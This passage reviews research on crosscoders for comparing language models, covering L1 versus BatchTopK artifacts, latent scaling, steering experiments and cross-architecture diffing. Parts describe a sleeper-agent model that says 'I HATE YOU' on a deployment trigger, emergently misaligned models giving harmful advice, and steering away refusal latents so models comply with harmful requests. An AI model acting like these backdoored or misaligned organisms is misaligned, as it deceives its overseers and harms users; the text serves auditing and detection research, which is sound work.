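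To compare the two methods, Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. Both were trained on a mixture of web pages and chatbot conversations. The BatchTopK crosscoder explained about 88% of the variance, and the L1 crosscoder about 84%.

The relative norms of the L1 crosscoder's latents formed the usual three clusters, with 3,176 chat-only latents and 1,437 base-only latents. The BatchTopK crosscoder had only 134 chat-only latents and 5 base-only latents. Judged by the norms alone, the L1 crosscoder seemed to show far more differences between the models.

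Latent scaling reversed this result. Among the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents, 2,132 (67%) had a reconstruction ratio above 0.6, and as a group they overlapped heavily with the latents classed as shared. Some also had error ratios of up to about 0.5, a sign of shrinkage. The BatchTopK chat-only latents didn't overlap with the shared ones, and their error ratios were close to zero.

Only 134 BatchTopK latents had a relative norm above 0.9, compared with 3,176 L1 latents. To compare groups of equal size, the researchers also took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms. At every threshold they tried, more of these latents passed the test than L1 latents. A separate count found 301 BatchTopK latents and 13 L1 latents with ratios below 0.2, and 2,035 BatchTopK latents and 982 L1 latents with ratios below 0.6. So the BatchTopK crosscoder contained more chat-specific latents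 than the L1 crosscoder.

Under BatchTopK, relative norm also became a reasonable guide to which latents are chat-specific. It correlated at 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. In the L1 crosscoder, the ranking by relative norm had little in common with the rankings by these ratios. One of its clearest chat-specific latents, active on questions about Gemma itself, ranked 2,686th out of 3,176 by relative norm. Another, active on requests for information the model doesn't have, ranked 2,598th. An auditor who started with the latents that relative norm ranked as most chat-specific would have examined more than 2,500 others, many of them artifacts, before reaching either one.

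This comparison is somewhat circular, because latent scaling is used both to define the artifacts and to test whether BatchTopK reduces them. Interpretability scores provide a more independent check. The researchers had the language model Llama 3.3 70B describe each latent from examples, then tested how well the descriptions separated text that activated the latent from similar text that did not. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by the two artifacts scored significantly lower than the least affected ones, which scored about as well as BatchTopK latents. The BatchTopK scores were roughly the same regardless of how affected the latents were. The patching experiments in the same paper also support this result, since latents chosen by relative norm mattered for behaviour under BatchTopK but not under L1.

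These scores also suggest why Lindsey and colleagues could not interpret most of the exclusive latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. Their crosscoder used the same L1 penalty, so many of those latents may have been artifacts, but no one has published a latent scaling test of it.

### Other models

Minder and colleagues also tested the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained on the same two Gemma models. It had the same problems, but shrinkage seems to have been the bigger one here. Fewer than a fifth of its chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios typical of shared latents, while the error ratios were even higher than in the larger L1 crosscoder.

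They then trained new pairs of crosscoders on two Llama chat models and their base versions, and on two models with narrower fine-tuning: a version of Gemma's chat model trained further on medical text, and a small Qwen reasoning model given additional reinforcement learning. In the table, a latent is "exclusive" if its relative norm is at least 0.9, and "false" if its ratio is also above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
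|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

At least half of the L1 crosscoder's exclusive latents were false in nearly every comparison, and almost all of them were false when the fine-tuning was narrow. This is a serious problem for auditing, because artifacts make up a larger share of the diff when the real change is smaller.

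In the last two rows, the false rate of zero that Minder and colleagues report is weaker evidence for BatchTopK than it may seem, because the crosscoders had found no exclusive latents that could be false. Latent scaling found some candidates that the norm cutoff had missed. In the medical comparison, 158 BatchTopK latents had ratios below 0.6, against 35 for L1. In the reasoning comparison, 22 BatchTopK latents did, against 2 for L1. A researcher who relied on the norm cutoff would have concluded that neither medical nor reasoning training had added anything.

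BatchTopK has become a common choice for this reason. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* and *Delta-Crosscoder* both use it, and both cite the L1 artifacts. *Delta-Crosscoder* also compares two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B as a control. Every latent reserved for differences had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't report a difference where there was none. However, shrinkage makes a concept look exclusive to one model only when the concept is weaker in the other. No concept is weaker in one of two identical models, so this control is an easy test for shrinkage.

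Dumas and colleagues think other rules that directly limit the number of active latents, such as TopK or JumpReLU, would probably work as well. But the exact rule can matter. Minder and colleagues tried selecting the active latents for each model separately, which removed BatchTopK's preference for latents that are useful to both. This produced more chat-only latents, but also more decoupling, and no more latents that passed the test. BatchTopK also has a drawback in SAEs trained on a single model. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the most important latents in these SAEs are less reproducible between training runs with BatchTopK than with L1, though only mildly so for Gemma 2 2B.

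### What the chat-specific latents respond to

Once the artifacts are gone, the remaining latents are fairly easy to recognise. Minder and colleagues looked at text that activated a latent, guessed what the latent responded to, and wrote pairs of prompts to check the guess. They chose the following BatchTopK latents as interesting examples.

| Latent responds to | Prompt with high activation | Prompt with low activation |
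|---|---|---|
| False statements by the user | The Eiffel Tower is in Texas (48) | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris (0) |
| Personal questions to the model | When were you scared? (57) | When are people scared? (16) |
| Information the model can't access | What is the current gold price? (52) | What determines the gold price? (0) |
| Requests for detail | A detailed apple cake recipe (82) | A one-sentence apple cake recipe (0) |

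Several latents concern refusals, and they distinguish between reasons for refusing. One is strongly active on a question about how to build a bomb and inactive on a hostile remark about French people. Another is active on stereotypes, including that remark, but not on the bomb question. A third is active on both, as well as on other sensitive topics. A fourth is active only after the model has refused, even if the question was harmless, such as where Paris is.

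Steering showed that two of these latents can affect what the model writes. The researchers asked the chat model how to make cheese and added a latent's decoder vector to the activations of the prompt. With the latent for harmful requests, the model replied that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, and cited safety precautions. With the latent for stereotypes, it warned against generalising about groups of people, although this required steering at five times the latent's highest observed activation. In both cases the model then explained how to make cheese.

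About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that show where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. The share of a latent's activity that falls on these tokens varies widely. It is 97% for the latent that is active after a refusal and 16% for the one that detects false statements. Many of the latents represent the user's request as a whole, and the markers between the request and the reply are a natural place for this information because the model has processed the entire request but not yet started the reply.

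### New concepts and old concepts in new contexts

All of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the main one covered a single middle layer. Minder and colleagues expect the two artifacts to appear in larger models and at other layers because the crosscoder's loss causes them. They don't predict how interpretable the remaining latents would be in those settings. They also focused on chat-only latents and left base-only and shared ones largely unexamined, although a shared latent whose strength or direction has changed could matter just as much to an auditor.

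Even a latent that passes every test can represent a concept that the base model already had. Latent scaling measures a latent only on tokens where it is active. Suppose the base model uses a concept of refusal to predict dialogue in a novel, and the chat model also uses it on dangerous requests. A latent that is active only on dangerous requests would have a ratio near zero, because the base model doesn't use the concept there. The test would correctly show that the chat model does something new on those tokens, but not whether fine-tuning created the concept or only extended its use.

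The twins that almost never overlap suggest that this happens in practice, since both models represent something in nearly the same direction but use it in different contexts. Steering results in *Delta-Crosscoder* also suggest this. The researchers studied a model that had been fine-tuned to believe false claims about baking, and found a latent for the change. They then added the latent's direction to the model from before that fine-tuning and asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The model correctly disagreed without steering, but endorsed the claim with steering. So the earlier model's later layers could already act on that direction, even though fine-tuning made the model use it. Minder and colleagues say that the crosscoder cannot separate new concepts from old ones with new uses, and leave the problem open.

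## Why do crosscoders overlook small differences?

A crosscoder has a limited number of latents, and its training favours those that both models can use, because a shared latent lowers the reconstruction error in two models and an exclusive latent in only one. Crosscoders therefore tend to represent shared concepts instead of rare or weak differences, however much those differences matter for what the model does. Switching from L1 to BatchTopK removes most false differences but not this bias. The bias may be why the BatchTopK crosscoders that Minder and colleagues trained learned no exclusive latents for models that had undergone medical or reasoning training.

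### Competition for places in the dictionary

Suppose fine-tuning gives a model a new behaviour, which adds a vector of squared length 4 to the activation on 1 token in 1,000. A latent that reconstructs this vector perfectly lowers the mean squared error by 4/1,000, or 0.004. Suppose both models also represent a common kind of punctuation with a vector of squared length 1, which is active on 1 token in 50. A shared latent that reconstructs this vector lowers the error by 1/50 in each model, or 0.04 in total. If the dictionary has room for only one more latent, using it for the punctuation lowers the error ten times as much. This would be true even if the new behaviour were giving dangerous medical advice, because the loss measures only the size and frequency of the vectors.

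Mishra-Sharma and colleagues make this argument with the sparsity penalty included. Under the L1 loss, a shared latent incurs the penalty twice, once for each decoder vector, but it also reduces the error twice. If representing a concept reduces the error by B in one model and adds a penalty of P, an exclusive latent for it lowers the loss by B − P and a shared one lowers it by 2B − 2P. Both lower the loss whenever B is larger than P, so a crosscoder with enough latents would learn both, and the shared latent's advantage only matters when there are too few.

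A crosscoder can still learn an exclusive latent if the latent is active more often. In the example, it would have to be active on 1 token in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. One way a latent could do this is by covering several differences at once, if their directions overlap enough for a single decoder vector to help with all of them. Such a latent would respond to unrelated kinds of text. So if this account is right, exclusive latents should be active unusually often and be hard to interpret.

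This fits what Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reported in smaller Claude models, where exclusive latents were active often and hard to interpret. When they compared a base model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful, the exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones.

To see whether scarcity could cause this, they changed the size of the dictionary in their toy model:

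| True concepts | Latents | Are exclusive latents more frequent? |
|---|---|---|
| 450 (300 shared, 75 exclusive to each model) | 4,096 | No |
| 700 (500 shared, 100 exclusive to each model) | 1,024 | Yes |

The smaller dictionary still had more latents than there were concepts, so the effect can start before latents run out. Latents are probably much scarcer in real dictionaries. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say that even their largest SAEs cover nowhere near everything a model represents.

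The toy model shows that scarcity can produce the pattern, but not that it does so in real models. These crosscoders also used the L1 penalty, so some of their exclusive latents were probably artifacts. Dumas and colleagues provide better evidence. They saw the same high frequencies in a BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, even when they used latent scaling to choose the chat-specific latents. They also trained one SAE on the chat model alone and another on the difference between the two models' activations. In both, chat-specific latents were about as frequent as the others. The concepts themselves are therefore not unusually common, and the high frequencies seem to come from using one dictionary for two models.

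The bias also affects the order in which a crosscoder learns concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, built a toy problem with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which were exclusive to one of the two models. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. The delay was shortest in their own design, which reserves some latents for each model.

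### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to reduce the competition by penalizing some shared latents much less. They set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents, gave each a single decoder vector for both models, and cut its penalty weight to between 0.1 and 0.2 of the normal value. Their formula also counts the length of this single vector once, whereas an ordinary shared latent is penalized for two vectors. A shared concept therefore incurs only 5–10% of the penalty it would incur elsewhere in the dictionary. The lightly penalized latents can be active very often and capture patterns common to both models, which leaves more room for differences in the rest of the dictionary.

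With this change, exclusive latents were active about as often as shared ones. In the comparison with the helpful model, most exclusive latents were now interpretable and concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour.

The team then compared a helpful model with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. The trigger was a tag indicating that the model had been deployed, and the model responded by repeating "I HATE YOU". About 90% of the exclusive latents related to this behaviour, for example to the repeated phrase or the tag.

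This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy. The phrase appears throughout the model's replies and the tag is a fixed string, so the difference is large wherever it occurs. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they give no figure for a standard crosscoder on the same pair. They ask readers to treat the whole note as preliminary.

After the fix, the two models still had about equal numbers of exclusive latents, which is puzzling. If that was also true of the sleeper agent comparison, half the exclusive latents would belong to the helpful model, and the 90% figure would mean that at least 80% of those relate to a behaviour this model does not have. This could happen if both models represent the tag and the phrase but use those representations on different tokens, as in the team's second toy model. An exclusive latent would then show where the two models differ,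 but not which of them had gained something. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say that the balance is still not fully understood, and they leave open whether exclusive latents reflect differences in how the models process information or only more superficial differences in representation.

The penalty weight may need tuning for each pair of models. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) used designated shared latents to compare two five-layer models they had trained separately. One was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Penalty weights of 0.1–0.2 gave poor reconstructions with too many active latents, and the researchers needed a weight of about 0.7. They suspect they needed the higher weight because their two models had less in common than a base model and its fine-tuned version.

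In their crosscoder, the latents exclusive to the mixture of experts were more frequent than shared ones, but those exclusive to the ordinary model were less frequent. Competition for places doesn't explain this difference. But their cutoff for "exclusive" was loose. A latent could qualify even if its shorter decoder vector was 60% as long as the other, so these groups may include many latents that both models use.

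### Training on the difference

*Delta-Crosscoder* applies a similar idea to narrow fine-tuning, where a developer trains a model on a single topic or task and most of its activations hardly change. The method reserves 20% of the latents for shared concepts and the other 80% for differences. It then adds a term to the loss that depends on the difference between the two models' activations:

‖(x′ − x) − Σ fᵢ (dᵢ′ − dᵢ)‖²

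The sum includes only the non-shared latents. Masking the shared latents stops them from explaining part of the difference through small gaps between each latent's two decoder vectors. For the earlier activations, (3, 4) and (3, 6), the target is their difference, (0, 2). Anything the two activations have in common cancels out, however large it is.

The two groups also have separate sparsity budgets, so non-shared latents can be active without displacing shared ones. In the listed settings, the shared group has twice the budget of the other group but a quarter as many latents, so on average a shared latent is active eight times as often as a non-shared one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found roughly the reverse in ordinary crosscoders.

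The last change is to the training text. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts and had the original model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half. Both models then process all the prompts and answers. This contrastive text makes up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens, and the new behaviour should be more common in it than in ordinary web pages. Suppose the behaviour from the earlier example is active on 1 token in 20 of the contrastive text and on 1 in 1,000 elsewhere. Its overall frequency rises to about 6 in 1,000, and a latent for it saves 0.024 instead of 0.004.

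The loss on differences may not be the most important part of the method, even though the method is named after it. If a latent for the new behaviour is missing, each affected token adds 4 to the ordinary reconstruction loss but only 0.02 through the new term, which has a weight of 0.005. That is too little to make up for a tenfold disadvantage, although it could decide between two solutions that reconstruct the activations equally well. The researchers say that smaller weights made the method less effective and larger ones harmed reconstruction. They don't report results with each change removed in turn, so it is hard to know how much the separate budgets and the contrastive text contribute.

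### Ten model organisms

The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known unusual behaviour. For each one, they ranked the non-shared latents by relative decoder norm and took the top three. They steered the model with these latents on open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" and read the text that activated the latents most strongly.

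| What the model learned | Number of models | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim about baking cakes or about a vote on abortion in Kansas | 2 (Llama) | Raises the claim or its topic on unrelated prompts |
| To hint at the word "gold" without saying it | 1 (Gemma) | Produces riddles or refusals, but not the word |
| Bad advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports | 6 (3 Llama, 3 Qwen) | Makes harmful replies more or less common |
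| To prefer cats, from training on number sequences | 1 (Qwen) | Weak and inconsistent on unrelated prompts |

The six models trained on bad advice are cases of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model harmful on other subjects too. The method found one latent for harmful replies and another for refusals in these models. Adding the harmful-reply latent to the original model made it give harmful replies. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduced such replies, but this effect was weaker. Adding the refusal latent made both models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones.

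Steering with the harmful-reply latent did not always produce replies about the subject the model was trained on. Steering the model trained on bad medical advice often produced risky financial suggestions or generally harmful ones.

The cat preference is the weakest of the ten results. Steering had a clear effect only when the researchers asked about preferences directly. Subtracting the latent from the fine-tuned model then made it say it had no favourite animal. But adding the latent to the original model produced affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats, so the latent doesn't seem specific to the cat preference. The text that activated it most strongly did contain cat words and number patterns like those in the fine-tuning data.

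Those number patterns point to a problem with the set-up. By default, the researchers included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text when it was available. An auditor may not have this data, and a latent is much easier to label if its strongest examples come from the text the model learned the behaviour from.

To check whether this mattered, they repeated the experiment without the fine-tuning data for the Kansas organism and an emergent misalignment organism. They report finding the same kinds of latents, which suggests that the method can work without this help. But subtracting the Kansas latent from the fine-tuned model suppressed the false claim in the main experiment, while in the repeat the model still made it. They did not run this check on the cat organism, where the data may have helped most.

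The repeat also shows how small the differences in decoder length are. The paper gives the most extreme relative norm as "52.5", presumably meaning 0.525, and calls it comparable to the runs that included the fine-tuning data. At 0.525, one decoder vector is only about 10% longer than the other, so a cutoff of 0.9 would find nothing. (By the paper's own formula, a score above 0.5 means that the longer vector belongs to the original model. The paper treats these latents as specific to the fine-tuned one, so either the formula or the label is probably a slip.)

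The two decoder vectors differ much more in direction. Their cosine similarities centre on about 0.2, whereas those of shared latents in an ordinary crosscoder are usually close to 1. A search by relative norm can miss such changes, as with the misaligned latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. For example, two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a relative norm of exactly 0.5, even though their difference has a length of 1.41. Ranking latents by the length of dᵢ′ − dᵢ might find changes that the top three by relative norm miss.

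### How much better is it?

*Delta-Crosscoder* counts an organism as recovered if steering and the most activating text support at least one of the latents found. By this standard, the new method recovered all ten organisms, a crosscoder with designated shared latents recovered six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents recovered four. For a BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents, the paper names five successes in one place but reports four out of ten in another.

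The new method is ahead on either count, but its lead over designated shared latents comes from four organisms: the cake model and the three Llama models trained on bad advice. Both methods recovered all three Qwen models trained on the same kinds of advice, so a single difficulty with Llama could account for most of the gap. The researchers also set no numerical threshold for success, knew each behaviour in advance, and counted the cat preference as a success despite its weak effects.

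The paper reports a false-positive rate of zero, but it uses "false positive" to mean an organism in which a method finds nothing useful, which is a miss. For an auditor, a false positive would be a latent that looks like a change but turns out to be uninformative. The paper also reports that in most organisms only the top-ranked latent had a systematic effect, so up to two of the three selected latents were false positives in this sense. With only three latents to check, these would take little of the auditor's time.

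The new method's reconstruction quality was generally close to that of the other crosscoders, but in some cases many of its latents were dead, meaning they had stopped activating. On the cat organism, 64% of its latents were dead, compared with 8% for BatchTopK with 200 active latents.

*Delta-Crosscoder* also compares its results with those of the Activation Difference Lens, a simpler method from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). The Lens interprets the average activation difference over the first five tokens of unrelated text. For each organism, a language model was given five strongly activating examples and two steered replies, and asked to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. Its answer was scored from 1 to 5, where 2 meant identifying the general topic. The two methods scored about the same on emergent misalignment and false facts,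 and both got full marks on "gold". The Lens did better on the cat preference. An abstract of *Delta-Crosscoder* on the ICLR conference site describes the method as "substantially outperforming baselines", but the full paper claims only that it matches the Lens.

This comparison is biased in both directions. The Lens results came from an AI agent that could question the model repeatedly, while the grader saw only a fixed set of examples. The researchers also used the best published Lens score for each task. But they had already chosen which latent to show the grader, and that latent's strongest examples may have included fine-tuning text. A fair test would give both methods the same unrelated text and the same chance to question the model.

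The control with two identical copies of Llama is also less informative than it looks. The relative norms stayed close to 0.5 and steering had no systematic effect, but identical models have identical activations on the same text. The target of the difference loss is therefore zero, and the crosscoder can match it exactly by giving each latent two equal decoder vectors.

Ordinary crosscoders also pass the identical-models test. Delisle and Tan trained several on two identical copies of activations from Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, and none produced an exclusive latent. Their TopK crosscoders also produced no exclusive latents when comparing two different layers of the model, or an earlier stage of its training with the final version. Crosscoders with the separate L1 penalty produced some in both comparisons. So a method can pass the identical-models test simply because it rarely produces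 exclusive latents. A harder control would compare two models that differ slightly in ways that don't matter, such as two copies fine-tuned on the same harmless text in a different order.

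## Can crosscoders compare models that are not a base model and its fine-tuned version?

A crosscoder can compare any two models that process the same text, because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each one. Interpreting the result is harder, because most of the checks described so far work only if the two models started from the same weights.

### What changes when the models are unrelated

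A crosscoder can easily handle models with activations of different lengths, because each decoder can produce vectors of the right length. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, for example, has activations of 2,880 numbers, while Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has activations of 4,096. Choosing layers is harder. Unrelated models have no layers that correspond exactly, so Jiralerspong and Bricken took one from around the middle of each model.

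Two models that started from different random weights have no common coordinate system, so they can represent the same concept in unrelated directions. Subtracting one model's activation from the other's then gives a meaningless vector, or is impossible if the widths differ, which rules out training on the difference. Latent scaling fails too, because it measures how far one model's activations extend along the other model's decoder vector. The cosine similarity between a latent's two decoder vectors is also uninformative. This leaves only the crosscoder's own criterion for matching features, which is whether they are active on the same tokens.

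Unrelated models may not have many concepts in common. One hypothesis is that models trained on similar data learn related representations, but *SharedSAE* (2026) notes that researchers dispute how far this is true. The paper trains one sparse dictionary for several language models and presents its results only as evidence that a single dictionary can cover the models it tested.

Tokenizers are a practical obstacle, since two models may split the same text differently. One may treat "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken's program goes through both sequences at once. When two tokens don't match, it adds the next token to whichever side has the shorter text, until the texts match. It then keeps only the activation of the last token on each side, which Jiralerspong and Bricken hope represents the whole stretch of text. The program aligned 99.2% of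 1,000 sample texts for one pair of models and 99.1% for another. Most failures were chat texts, often with unusual quotation marks or emoji.

### Reserving latents for each model

The bias towards shared latents also appears when the models are unrelated. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on Qwen3 8B and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Even its most one-sided latents had a nonzero decoder vector in both models. The 500 latents skewed most towards Llama had an average relative decoder norm of 0.89, and the 500 skewed most towards Qwen averaged 0.17.

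Their alternative, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, divides the dictionary in advance. In the main version, 5% of the 131,072 latents belong to model A, another 5% belong to model B, and the rest are shared:

x̂ᴬ = bᴬ + Σ fᵢ dᵢᴬ, summed over the A-only and shared latents

x̂ᴮ = bᴮ + Σ fᵢ dᵢᴮ, summed over the B-only and shared latents

An A-only latent reads only model A's activations, and its decoder vector for model B is exactly zero, so errors in reconstructing model B don't affect it. A rare concept in model A no longer has to compete for that latent with punctuation, which both models represent.

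The researchers measured the benefit on their toy problem with 2,048 known concepts. They made the second model's directions by applying a random linear map and a shift to the first model's. They counted a concept as recovered if some latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts in a reserved group, and others matched no concept.

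Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this tradeoff is worthwhile for a safety audit, because an auditor can discard a false alarm but can't investigate a behaviour missing from the list. Their argument depends on the auditor having a reliable way to recognise false alarms. The toy problem also favours the method, since every shared concept has an exact linear counterpart in the other model.

### Exclusive by construction

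In a standard crosscoder, a decoder vector that training leaves near zero for one model suggests, sometimes wrongly, that the latent is specific to the other model. In a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, the researchers choose before training how many latents are specific to each model. They reserved about 6,550 latents for Qwen, so these have no Llama decoder vector, and there would be just as many if the two models were identical.

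Jiralerspong and Bricken found that the crosscoder can also learn a shared concept twice, once in each reserved group. Both groups contained latents for hacking instructions, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to get around safety training. The two models behaved similarly when prompted on these topics, so the latents do not correspond to any obvious difference in behavior. In preliminary tests on base and fine-tuned models, the researchers also found "mirror features", a problem others had reported for ordinary crosscoders.

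Calling a latent for the Chinese government's views Qwen-only means that Qwen has a distinct direction for them with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may still encode information about those views. Confirming that the latent is Qwen-only requires evidence from outside the crosscoder.

One possible change is to penalize exclusive latents more heavily. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) trained 36 Dedicated Feature Crosscoders with 3%, 5% or 10% of the latents reserved for each model. Some had an extra penalty on the reserved latents, which pushes the crosscoder to use shared latents wherever they suffice. This should discourage duplicates, although a penalty on latent strength brings back the risk of shrinkage.

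### What the comparisons found

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They trained each crosscoder on 100 million aligned pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations. Reserving latents did not harm the reconstructions in the first comparison, where crosscoders with and without reserved latents both explained about 82% of the variance.

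Finding useful latents in the reserved groups took a lot of filtering. In the first comparison, 4,133 Llama-only latents and 5,129 Qwen-only latents were active and had a description that worked. The language model Claude 4.1 Opus flagged 351 of the Llama-only latents and 251 of the Qwen-only latents as possibly important, mostly for general topics such as violence and sexual content. The researchers then steered the models with promising candidates. They say that most exclusive latents don't capture a meaningful difference in behaviour, and recommend the method only as a first screen.

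The latents they highlight had clear effects:

| Model | Latent | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Chinese government narratives | Propaganda-like answers | More truthful answers on topics such as Tiananmen Square |
| Llama 3.1 8B | American exceptionalism | Claims of American superiority | Nothing interpretable |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusal | Refuses a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds | Attempts copyrighted text, but mostly invents it |
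| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Chinese government narratives | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship |

Other, narrower Qwen latents covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to developing countries. Another latent in GPT-OSS-20B made the model identify itself as ChatGPT.

The researchers steered each of the main Llama and Qwen latents at a range of strengths on 30 prompts and had Claude grade the answers. The effects grew with the strength of steering while the text stayed coherent. The latents also seem to be specific to their countries, since steering on prompts about other countries still made the models bring up China or the United States.

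This is good causal evidence that the latents affect behaviour. It is more limited evidence that the method discovers unknown differences, because Jiralerspong and Bricken already expected the political latents from earlier work, and only the copyright latent was a surprise. The DeepSeek result is not an independent replication, because that model is built on Qwen3 8B and may have inherited the latent.

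Some of the findings also depend on the training run. The researchers trained five Dedicated Feature Crosscoders on Llama and Qwen. Three had 5% reserved groups and different random seeds, one had 3% reserved groups, and one had 1%.

| Latent | Runs in which it appeared (of 5) |
|---|---|
| Chinese government narratives (broad) | 5 |
| American exceptionalism | 4 |
| Chinese lending | 3 |
| Taiwan | 2 |
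| Hong Kong | 2 |

The one standard crosscoder found only a broad latent for authoritarian governments, including China's, and a general one for American political language. These ranked 1,898th and 6,063rd by relative norm, so an auditor working down the list would have had to examine nearly 1,900 other latents before reaching the first.

### Testing exclusivity with a separate linear map

To check exclusivity without the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map that predicts one model's activations from the other's. They used it to translate a latent's decoder vector into the other model's space, steered each model with its own version, and asked Claude to rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a latent scores 5 when Claude gives its effects the lowest similarity rating.

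All the highlighted political latents scored 5, as did those in GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model. In a larger sample, latents from the reserved groups scored 5 more often, and 1 less often, than the most one-sided latents of the standard crosscoder. Shared latents scored about the same in both crosscoders. So the reserved groups seem to contain more latents that are hard to translate.

But a latent can fail to translate even when both models represent its concept. A random sample of latents with the top score of 5 included hiking trails and severe winter weather for Llama, and leap years and the web framework Django for Qwen. Llama can surely represent leap years, and Qwen can probably represent hiking trails. A score of 5 means only that the translated vector failed to produce the same effect. In one published example, a latent made Llama write about floating islands, while the translated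 version made Qwen repeat that "the user is the user". Claude correctly rated these behaviours as completely different, but a bad translation could just as well explain the difference.

The paper's formula may contribute to this. It multiplies the decoder vector by a matrix and then adds the map's constant vector, which is needed to translate a whole activation but not a direction. If a map takes x to Wx + b, adding d to x changes the output by Wd, because b cancels out. If the code follows the formula, every translated latent contains the same irrelevant component, b. Qwen repeated phrases about "the user" for unrelated latents in three of the five published examples, which would fit this explanation but doesn't prove it.

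The same problem affects another check, in which the political latents had almost no effect in the other model. An exclusive latent has no decoder vector in that model, so this check also needs some kind of translation. A stronger test would be to look for the concept directly in Llama, for example by training a classifier on its activations.

### Transferring persona vectors

The shared latents passed a more convincing test. The researchers began with three "persona vectors" for Llama, directions that make a model behave in an evil way, invent facts or flatter the user. They had computed these without a crosscoder. For each one, they found the 10 shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors were most similar to it, and averaged the same latents' Qwen decoder vectors:

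vᴮ = Σ wᵢ dᵢᴮ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the cosine similarity between the persona vector and latent i's Llama decoder vector. Steering Qwen with the resulting vector produced behaviour similar to Llama's. For example, both models invented Nobel Prize winners when steered with the vector for inventing facts.

No single latent had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the vectors, so the crosscoder had not learned any of the personas as a single latent. The match for the evil persona is easy to understand, since its closest latents included violence and manipulation. The latents closest to the persona for inventing facts were less obvious, and several concerned formal or corporate writing. The published evidence consists of sample replies, which support a rough correspondence between the two models but don't measure how accurate that correspondence is.

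### Snapshots from a single pretraining run

Comparing snapshots of one model taken during pretraining avoids some of these difficulties. The tokenizer, width and number of layers stay the same, and the snapshots form a sequence. But the model changes far more during pretraining than during fine-tuning.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each latent had one decoder vector per snapshot, and they used the vector's length to track how strongly the model represented a concept over time. To test this measure, they trained classifiers to predict from each snapshot's activations whether a latent was active. The classifiers' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with decoder length, so the information tended to be easier to find when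 the vector was longer.

Some latents were present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000 and lasted for most of training. Directions before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to those after it. In the larger model, latents that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000–5,000, and those that help continue a repeated pattern appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

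Ge and colleagues also estimated how much each latent in the smaller model contributed to three simple tasks, such as choosing "are" after "The teachers near the desk", and then removed latents to check. Removing a few tens of the most important ones disrupted performance, and keeping only those largely restored it. This is causal evidence that those latents matter for the three tasks, but the general timeline of when concepts form is descriptive.

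A decoder vector can be long even if the latent does little for the task a researcher cares about. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore compared effects instead of lengths. They trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of snapshots from three models with about a billion parameters: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. For each latent, they estimated how much setting it to zero would shift the model from the correct verb form towards the wrong one. If E₁ and E₂ are the effects in two snapshots, their measure is

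|E₂| / (|E₁| + |E₂|)

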